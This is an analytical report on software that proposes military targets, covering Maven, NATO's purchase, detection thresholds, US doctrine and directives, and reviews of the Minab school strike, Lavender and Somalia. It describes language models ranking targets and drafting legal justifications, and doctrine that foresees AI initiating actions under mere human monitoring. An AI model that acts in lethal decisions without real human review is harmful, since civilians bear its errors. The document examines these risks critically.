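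In the invented port example, a drone photographed a long truck leaving a quarry. A detection model compares the picture with patterns it has learned from labelled images, and typically returns a box around the truck, a label such as "missile launcher" and a score. The truck appears on the map. If an operator accepts the detection, it moves into what Stanley called a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff then pair it with a weapon, and the holder of engagement authority decides whether to strike. Stanley said people had previously done this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand.

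| Step | What public accounts describe | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Satellites, signals intelligence and other sources | How the system treats old or contradictory records |
| Object detection | Software identifies possible military targets | The score a detection needs before it appears |
| Candidate on screen | A digital map display | Whether the operator also sees the original image and any contrary evidence |
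| Human acceptance | A person moves the detection into the workflow | What the person must check first, and whether a rejection leaves a record |
| Weapon pairing | Central Command has tested software that recommends weapons | How much of the pairing software now does |
| Commander's approval | Officials state that humans make the decision | How much of the underlying evidence reaches the commander |

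Weapon pairing is one of the more obscure steps. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the command had tried a tool that recommended weapons and plans of attack, and that the tool had often done worse than people. The software may have improved considerably since.

It is also unclear where validation fits. An operator who accepts the truck may mean only that it looks like a launcher and deserves attention, which is well short of validation. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) repeats a New Yorker report that a person using Maven can go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. The number of clicks doesn't show how much review takes place, since an officer might spend an hour with a lawyer between the second click and the third, or no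 time at all.

### Where language models come in

Unlike an object detector, which works on images, a language model works mainly on text, so it can search intercepted messages, patrol reports and old intelligence assessments for signs of a target. Several people familiar with American operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, had sifted data in the 2026 war with Iran and flagged potential targets for commanders. By their account, the model was used near the start of the process, as an object detector is. They did not make clear whether it also ranked the candidates or drafted parts of their target folders.

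The distinction affects how an analyst can check the result. An analyst who doubts a detector's label can look at the truck. If a language model describes the quarry as "probably a launcher storage site", the analyst has to find the source documents and check whether they support that description and whether five reports all repeat one informant. A well-written summary can make these checks seem unnecessary.

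In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Stanley described them as a network of AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks without a person starting each one. He said human judgement would remain central to every targeting decision.

### NATO's purchase

NATO has its own version, Maven Smart System NATO. The alliance's communications and information agency completed the purchase from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which SHAPE runs. NATO said the purchase took only six months from stating the requirement. It listed combining intelligence, targeting and planning among its uses, and said the system's applications included language models.

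The purchase of Maven came more than three years after the 2021 edition of AJP-3.9, so its procedures were not written with Maven in mind. A candidate target from Maven therefore has to meet the same requirements as any other.

NATO's purchase could make SHAPE's quality control less independent if its reviewers examine a bunker through the same software that the task force used to find it. The American Maven could cause the same problem even without the purchase, because a folder from Washington might begin with a software detection. A SHAPE reviewer would need to know that to judge how independent the sources are.

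### Entering through full validation

The safest time for software to propose candidate targets is before deliberate target development. Suppose a program searches a month of satellite images and marks 60 possible radar sites along the coast. Analysts discard the obvious errors and open target folders on the rest. The software affects which sites the analysts examine, but each site still has to pass every later check.

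An error at this point wastes time more often than it causes a strike, but it can go undetected if the later evidence comes from the same source as the first detection. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the April 2026 edition of JP 3-60 envisages AI helping to fill intelligence gaps, automate data flow and corroborate information by comparing several platforms. One family of software could then propose the radar, fill in its folder and supply the corroboration. The folder would look well supported, although much of the support might come from the same few images.

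Software can also help find mistakes in files that people have written. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check could reveal that an embassy has moved and nobody has updated the military's records.

### Entering through dynamic targeting

A candidate that appears during the current operations period can skip much of this preparation because others have already made many decisions about its category. The Council has approved missiles as a target set, and the time-sensitive target matrix has a row for loaded launchers. Once the truck from the quarry is labeled "missile launcher", all those decisions appear to apply to it.

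The staff still have to carry out the usual checks before a strike, but each would go differently if the truck were a crane lorry, so the checks depend on the label being right. In the deliberate process, analysts would have time to test the label before anyone considered an attack. Here the software may supply it while an officer is asking which aircraft can reach the truck.

General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, has given some evidence that American forces use AI in this faster way. He said at a university in April 2026 that the command had built a system able to "dynamically prosecute" more than 1,000 targets a day. It is unclear from his wording how many of those targets were new, because a dynamic target may already be on a validated list, and he may not have been using the term in its doctrinal sense.

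Rules for AI in targeting rarely distinguish between these situations. A proposal on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, would do so with a table that sets a procedure for each combination of targeting phase, tempo (deliberate, dynamic or time-sensitive) and role of the AI, from supporting a decision to recommending a strike and carrying it out. The proposal leaves the cells empty. To fill them in, a headquarters would have to decide, for example, whether an operator may accept a launcher detection based on one drone image when a strike could follow within minutes.

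### How a written criterion becomes a classification rule

Suppose the commander's criterion is "a vehicle carrying a ballistic missile and able to launch it". An officer can apply this criterion to an unfamiliar vehicle by considering its purpose. The officer can rule out a launcher with a broken erector arm because it can't launch anything, a wooden decoy because it isn't a vehicle, and a launcher displayed outside a museum because it poses no threat.

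Developers train a detection model to separate pictures labelled "launcher" from other pictures, then choose a score above which it reports a detection. The working criterion becomes whether something scores above that threshold. The model has no access to the commander's purpose, and this criterion may differ from the commander's stated criterion in ways that nobody intended. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood in open desert, the model may miss one under trees. If the pictures included few crane lorries, it may misclassify a folded crane as a missile tube. Pictures also don't show whether a closed tube contains a missile, so the label cannot establish that the launcher is loaded.

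The choice of score matters as well. In this invented case, drones photograph 10,000 long trucks in a day, of which 20 are launchers.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers the model finds | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Other trucks it wrongly marks | 1 in 100, or about 100 | 1 in 1,000, or about 10 |
| Candidates on the screen | About 118 | About 24 |
| Share that are really launchers | About 15 percent | About 58 percent |
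| Launchers it misses | 2 | 6 |

Even at the high threshold, about four in ten candidates are ordinary trucks. The model wrongly marks only one ordinary truck in a thousand, but ordinary trucks so outnumber launchers that these errors make up many of the candidates. The score on the screen can therefore overstate the chance that a truck is a launcher. If half the developers' test pictures showed launchers, a score of 0.9 might have meant a 90 percent chance in the test but a much lower chance on a road where one truck in 500 is a launcher.

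Someone has to choose between the columns. A commander who fears a missile attack on a city may want the low threshold, provided that analysts can examine 118 trucks properly. If only three analysts are available and they have ten minutes, the high threshold may be wiser. The choice affects which trucks officers see as members of an approved category, so it is partly a targeting decision. If the developer sets the threshold, the commander may never learn that other settings were possible.

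A reasonable argument for the software is that developers can test a model on 10,000 pictures, publish the results to its users and apply the same rule at every headquarters. Officers also interpret criteria differently, and nobody can test a tired captain on that many pictures to measure how often he mistakes a crane for a launcher. The argument depends on somebody testing the model on the trucks, roads and weather of the actual operation, and on officers treating a detection as a reason to look further. One question The Cove proposes for legal officers is whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. For the truck, that evidence could come from a second sensor that picks up the launcher's radio, or from an analyst who examines the video before seeing the label.

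The rule the software applies can also change while the written criterion stays the same, when developers retrain the model on new pictures or the military replaces it with another company's. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how suddenly a replacement could happen. On 27 February 2026 the administration moved to end the company's federal work, and the case was still in court in April. International lawyers disagree about whether this kind of software needs a new legal review after such a change. An article in The Cove suggests that Australia should require one whenever a model is updated, retrained or replaced.

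In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. They found little or no direction in the core rules on managing training data, tracking a model's versions, deciding when to retrain it or noticing when its performance declines. Supplementary documents fill some of the gaps, but each programme office must assemble its own requirements. The study covers written policy, so Maven's managers may do better in practice than the rules require.

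### What the April 2026 doctrine adds

The April 2026 edition of JP 3-60 has a new chapter on the future of targeting. In the passages Bloomberg quoted, the chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. It expects a move to systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

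The size of this change would depend on the action. If software sends a drone to take a second look at the quarry while an operator watches, the worst result may be a wasted flight. If it starts an attack and the operator has 30 seconds to stop it, the attack goes ahead if the operator does not respond. Under the present arrangement, the truck is not attacked when an officer is busy, confused or away from the screen. The passages Bloomberg quoted from the chapter do not specify which actions the software would take.

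The same edition says forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation is no substitute for thinking or talking to others. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for clear ethical guidelines, but do not provide them. Whatever tool a force uses, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

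These cautions are sensible but hard for an officer to apply. "Over-reliance" could mean accepting a detection without looking at the image, or accepting 95 percent of detections after looking at every one. The passages on speed are easier to act on. The Joint Chiefs expect AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it, and to raise the tempo of operations.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in the spring that AI was not making lethal decisions. Both statements describe the present, so they don't contradict the new chapter, which is about the future. Neither makes clear whether detection counts as one of these decisions. Software that shows an officer 24 trucks out of 10,000 has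 not selected a target in the legal sense, but it has removed the other 9,976 from view. If nobody counts that as a critical decision, a human can be in the loop for every strike and still have little influence over which trucks were considered.

### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves most of this software out

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the definitions that determine what the directive covers. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

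Both definitions concern weapons. Maven can put the truck on a map but cannot fire at it. Under these definitions, the officer who accepts the detection and orders the strike counts as having selected the target, whether that officer spent an hour studying the video or two seconds reading the label.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes systems that use autonomy to find possible targets and point them out to an operator. Recognition software built into a drone can therefore fall under the directive, even though a program that does the same job in a headquarters falls outside it.

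If a commander launched a drone with orders to attack anything in the valley that its software classed as a launcher, and no officer had to accept the target first, the drone would be selecting targets and the directive would treat it as autonomous. The approved target set would not change this, because the directive's examples of a specific target group are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, whereas "missiles" covers every launcher in the country.

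Even the narrow version can fail. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt for them one by one, because a tank they find behind a barn might never have belonged to the formation the commander chose.

The directive does not define "appropriate" human judgement. The American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level varies with circumstances such as the weapon's function and the time available. That flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both a ship's missile defences and an armed drone, but it gives little help to an officer deciding how long to spend reviewing a launcher detection.

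Target-proposing software mostly falls outside the weapons policy's review, but other rules still apply. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement apply to the strike however the force found the target. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which aren't limited to weapons, also call for appropriate levels of judgement. The case for extending the weapons review to this software is that an error in Maven could affect many strikes by many different weapons. The case against is that intelligence software has always shaped targeting, and a review designed for missiles could delay routine updates to a map. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that label something as a target or rank it for attack.

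### The overdue revision and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the date, or it may have issued the text without announcing it, as it did with JP 3-60. The memorandum calls for the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it also directs the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It is therefore unclear from the memorandum whether the new directive will be stricter or looser, or whether it will extend beyond weapons.

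Congress is considering rules of its own in the annual defence authorization bill. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and try to specify what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to test systems in realistic conditions and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The committee would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Much of the text nevertheless supports military AI, which the committee wants the Pentagon to use more.

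The requirement that systems keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of a target could apply to the software in headquarters. For the truck at the quarry, an investigator could learn which image the model used, what score it gave and which version was running. Maven would have to comply only if it met the final law's definition of a covered system. The testing requirement also has a practical problem, because the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

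The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but lets the Pentagon decide how to resolve most of them.

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate bill stalled after a procedural vote failed on 14 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise at the end of November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress has to start again, with Democrats in charge of the committees. A law would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can revise or waive on its own.

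### British policy

The United Kingdom regulates military AI more broadly. Its main internal policy, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a program that proposes targets even if the program is separate from the weapon. The standard is "appropriate human oversight", and a wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. An officer reviewing a launcher detection would find these phrases about as hard to apply as the American one.

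Britain is building its own network for passing targets quickly between sensors and weapons. The government's 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would let a ship, aircraft or drone find a target and another unit strike it. British officers will also see candidate targets proposed by software in NATO headquarters and US-led coalitions, where another country may have chosen the model and the score at which it classifies a truck as a launcher.

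## Whether algorithmic nomination weakens the safeguards

Software that proposes targets can weaken the later checks by giving staff wrong information or producing candidates faster than they can examine them. It can also strengthen those checks, because a program can compare thousands of records in the time an analyst takes to read one. Much of the recent evidence comes from the 2026 war with Iran, and most of that is public only through press accounts of classified work.

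### Target numbers and review time

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that by the 32nd day the Trump administration put the total at 11,000, or roughly 320 a day after the first day. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), has described a rise in capacity from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

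It is unclear how many of the first 1,000 targets were new. American staffs build target folders in peacetime, so boards may have validated many of these targets long before the war. For any that were validated then, the officers on duty had less to do than the daily total suggests, and the main danger was that the folder was out of date.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the 2003 planners spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on each target. One person preparing 2,000 targets in two weeks would have about five minutes for each, even working 12 hours every day. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar may have meant only the work of assembling strike plans. Other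 people may also have reviewed the result.

A hypothetical example shows how volume affects review. If 12 reviewers each work 12 hours a day without a break, they have a combined 8,640 minutes a day.

| | 400 targets a day | 4,000 a day, same error rate | 4,000 a day, more accurate software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per target | 21.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Share wrong before review | 5 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent |
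| Wrong targets before review | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| Share of errors the reviewers catch | 80 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Wrong targets that get through | 4 | 100 | 40 |

If the error rate before human review stays the same, going from 400 to 4,000 targets a day raises the number of mistakes from 4 to 100 a day, because hurried reviewers miss more. More accurate software brings that down to 40. A force that took ten days to strike the same 4,000 targets by the slower method would also make 40 mistakes. The faster force therefore does no worse if it needed to strike all 4,000, but much worse if the extra 3,600 are on the list mainly because the software made them easy to find.

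The catch rates are the most doubtful part of this example. A twenty-minute review is better than a two-minute one only if the reviewer has access to evidence of the mistake.

### Vetting and the Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times. Democracy Now! reported over 170 dead. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The lowest figure, 123, comes from a Bloomberg report relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It covers only children, so it is compatible with the higher totals, but the gap between 157 and 168 is harder to explain.

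The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, but officials had described it to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarises that account. The main intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of the changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to that database. The Belgrade embassy error of 1999 had a similar cause.

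AI was involved in the Minab strike, but accounts differ on how much it mattered. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Hindustan Times reports that officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also cited cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, former military officials had told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame because they had supplied the stale data.

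These explanations are compatible. Some people let the record go out of date, and others relied on the software to detect the error. No public account suggests that a detection model misclassified an image of the school as a barracks, so Minab is weak evidence about how well such models recognise buildings and better evidence about vetting. Under the 2018 American doctrine, outside agencies vet only the targets that commanders consider doubtful, and a site that the database had listed as an IRGC facility for years probably didn't look doubtful. A recommendation from Maven would have given staff another reason not to request vetting.

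Software could also help commanders decide which targets to send for vetting. It could pick out a folder whose newest evidence is ten years old, or one whose latest image shows a wall that the description doesn't mention. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir built tools to "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that should disqualify a target. How often the tools find a real error is not public.

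### Validation and Lavender

An army could test a program on a sample, decide that it is accurate enough, and accept whatever it marks instead of having a board validate each target. The Israeli army reportedly did something close to this in Gaza with a system called Lavender.

Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage it marked as many as 37,000. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then gave officers general permission to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was that the person was a man.

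The army denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They write, citing later Washington Post reporting, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted.

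If they are right, the officers were less careless than Abraham's account implies, but the commanders' decision becomes more important. Choosing an acceptable confidence level for a whole list means accepting a number of errors in advance. If the 90 percent figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate that number, but it can't show who was listed by mistake.

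By the officers' account of Lavender, the Israeli army approved both a category of target, as the North Atlantic Council does with a target set, and a test for membership that it knew would be wrong about one time in ten. NATO's 2021 doctrine would not permit this, because it calls for validation of each target even within an approved set. But a headquarters could end up with the same practice without anyone authorising it, if a board checked 100 of 4,000 candidates and passed the rest.

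Software might also make validation stricter. No board can reread thousands of target folders every morning, but a program could list each target approved before the latest change in objectives or rules of engagement, and the board could suspend those targets until someone has reviewed them.

### Legal advice

Military Times reports that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance in the Iran war and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer may rewrite or discard such a draft, but one who starts with a finished argument for an attack has to search for the reasons against it, possibly within a couple of minutes and using the same folder the model used. A draft based on the mistaken label "IRGC facility" could have stated the law correctly throughout and still have justified bombing a school.

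The same model could instead be used to list possible objections to a target. For the radar-control bunker in the invented port example, these might be that the evidence is old, that it all comes from one defector, or that the country supplying the aircraft forbids strikes in that district. A good legal adviser would ask about these things anyway, and a list would save time without suggesting an answer. There seems to be no public comparison of lawyers' decisions with and without either kind of help.

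Hindustan Times reports that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and a criminal court would require stronger proof. Much of the legal argument will probably be about whether staff did everything feasible to verify the target. Tools that can search public sources in seconds make it harder to argue that a check was not feasible.

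### No-strike checks

Computers are good at comparing coordinates with a list. A program could have matched the Kunduz hospital's coordinates with the no-strike list well within the minute that the headquarters had, and it could check every target this way on a day with 1,000 strikes.

However, an automatic check against a no-strike list can't catch a protected site that is missing from the list. American no-strike lists start from a search of the intelligence database, and if the database listed the Minab school as an IRGC facility, that search would have missed it. The automatic check would then have found no conflict, and that result might have reassured people who would otherwise have looked at a recent photograph.

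To catch that error, the software has to use sources outside the military's own records, such as the school's website. This would produce false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 200 of 4,000 targets and ten of the flags are right. Staff who have just cleared 50 false alarms may not look closely at the next flag, especially if holding a target means explaining the delay to a general.

People can also reject a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

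### Casualty estimates

A program can work through the casualty formula in moments, so planners could compare more weapons, directions of attack and times of day. It could also replace the table of typical population densities with recent observations of the actual street.

None of this helps if the target is mislabeled. Staff who believed the Minab school was part of a military base would have had no reason to count the people inside as civilians, so even a perfect calculation could have given a low figure.

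Software can also affect where and when a force finds people. Abraham's sources said that a separate Israeli program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. The army denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

If the rules for authorising strikes stay the same, a better way of finding people could increase civilian deaths even if it never picks the wrong person. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 American and coalition air operations from 2007 to May 2025 and found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon civilian-protection official, explained that a suspect may be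 easier to locate at home at night, when the family is there too. The investigation linked the casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to the harm that commanders may accept.

### Positive identification

Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. In new terrain and uncertain conditions, the first generation of models was less than 30 percent accurate, and sometimes less than 10 percent, according to Manson's book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). A single percentage is of limited use unless the reader also knows the mix of objects and the weather, and current models may be much better.

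A correct detection can still lead to a bad strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the American sensors were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was not evidence that the people in it were hostile.

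People also make such errors without software. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an April 2018 strike in Somalia. A special operations task force watched live video of a pickup truck, logged each "adult male" who got in or out, and mistook a woman and her four-year-old daughter for a man. The strike killed both. A Pentagon inquiry found that some of the Americans were inexperienced but had followed standard procedures. If the team had trusted it, a program able to recognise a child in that video might have prevented the deaths.

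### The West Point experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadet could keep or change the original one. About half the recommendations were wrong.

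The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education, who did the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates are a better guide to what happens when software makes a mistake.

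The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that an overconfident briefing about a new tool could undo some of the cadets' caution.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, 44 percent of them with AI advice, which makes about 519 advised rounds whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. The results count 516.

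The experiment's results on training are encouraging but limited. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit and had no combat experience. No lives depended on their answers, and they judged ten aircraft rather than hundreds. They also had more AI training than the public, and the two groups took the test three years apart. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen Maven be right all week may therefore trust it more than a cadet trusts an unfamiliar adviser.

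The design also could not measure how people act when a machine gives no warning. Officials described a failure of this kind at Minab, where staff reportedly took the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

According to Manson, developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, and American forces began using the models there in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare civilian harm in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

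| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

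AI's part in either is much harder to determine. The Trump administration had already exempted parts of Somalia from Obama's "near certainty" rules in early 2017. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that US forces could then attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Strikes needed fewer checks by other agencies, and lower-ranking commanders could approve them. Because the exemption came some months before Maven, the "before" period already includes strikes under looser rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either.

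Shabibi acknowledges these factors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he says it is "nigh impossible" to establish its role across a large enough sample. His figures still give some reason to doubt that early Maven made strikes safer, because the other changes would have had to hide any improvement completely.

### Review after a strike

Software could make investigations much easier if it kept the kind of records the Senate committee's defence bill would require. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. With a good log, investigators could answer both questions in minutes. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, but the inquiry was still unpublished almost eight months later. The military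 also never released the results of its second review of the Barisha attack.

A large number of strikes makes review harder because each allegation may require video, witnesses and local knowledge. Software that speeds up targeting does not by itself speed up that work. In Somalia, US Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes near the town of Jamaame in November 2025, but said the evidence linking them to 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths did not meet its standard, a preponderance of the evidence. It did not specify whether it had interviewed victims or witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. In 2020 Airwars contended that the true civilian death toll in Somalia might be as much as 6,800 percent higher than the command's figure, The Intercept (2020) reported.

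Gaps like these can also introduce errors into the data used to test or retrain the software. If a model labels a farmer's truck as hostile, a strike destroys it, and the command never confirms that the driver was a civilian, the record shows a successful strike. Developers who use that record will count the model's mistake as a correct answer.

### Whether commanders still decide

Critics and defenders of these systems can agree that a person approved the strikes. Admiral Cooper of Central Command says humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led the command, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued human approval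 may not be enough.

The defenders have a good case. A commander can refuse a candidate, demand a second source or tell staff to raise the score at which detections appear. People working without this software bombed the wrong building in Belgrade and Kunduz. The Minab record was wrong for years before the war, and the slower methods then in use did not correct it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A program that compared each folder with recent images and public websites would have had a fair chance of catching the Minab error, probably a better chance than a tired analyst had that week.

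The officer who approves a strike usually sees only the candidates and evidence that others have selected. An officer who believed that the target in Minab was an IRGC site could have approved the strike in good faith, and a second officer with the same file would probably have agreed. Approval protects civilians when the officer has time, some evidence from outside the system, and a realistic chance to say no. The public accounts of Minab suggest that staff were short of time and outside evidence.

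The effect on safeguards depends largely on how commanders use the labour that software saves. In the invented example, a force that stays at 400 targets a day could use Maven for the clerical work and give its reviewers more than the current 21.6 minutes per target. At 4,000 a day, they would have only a tenth of the current time. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000. A commander with the same software could still keep 50 of the others and assign them to look for reasons not to strike.
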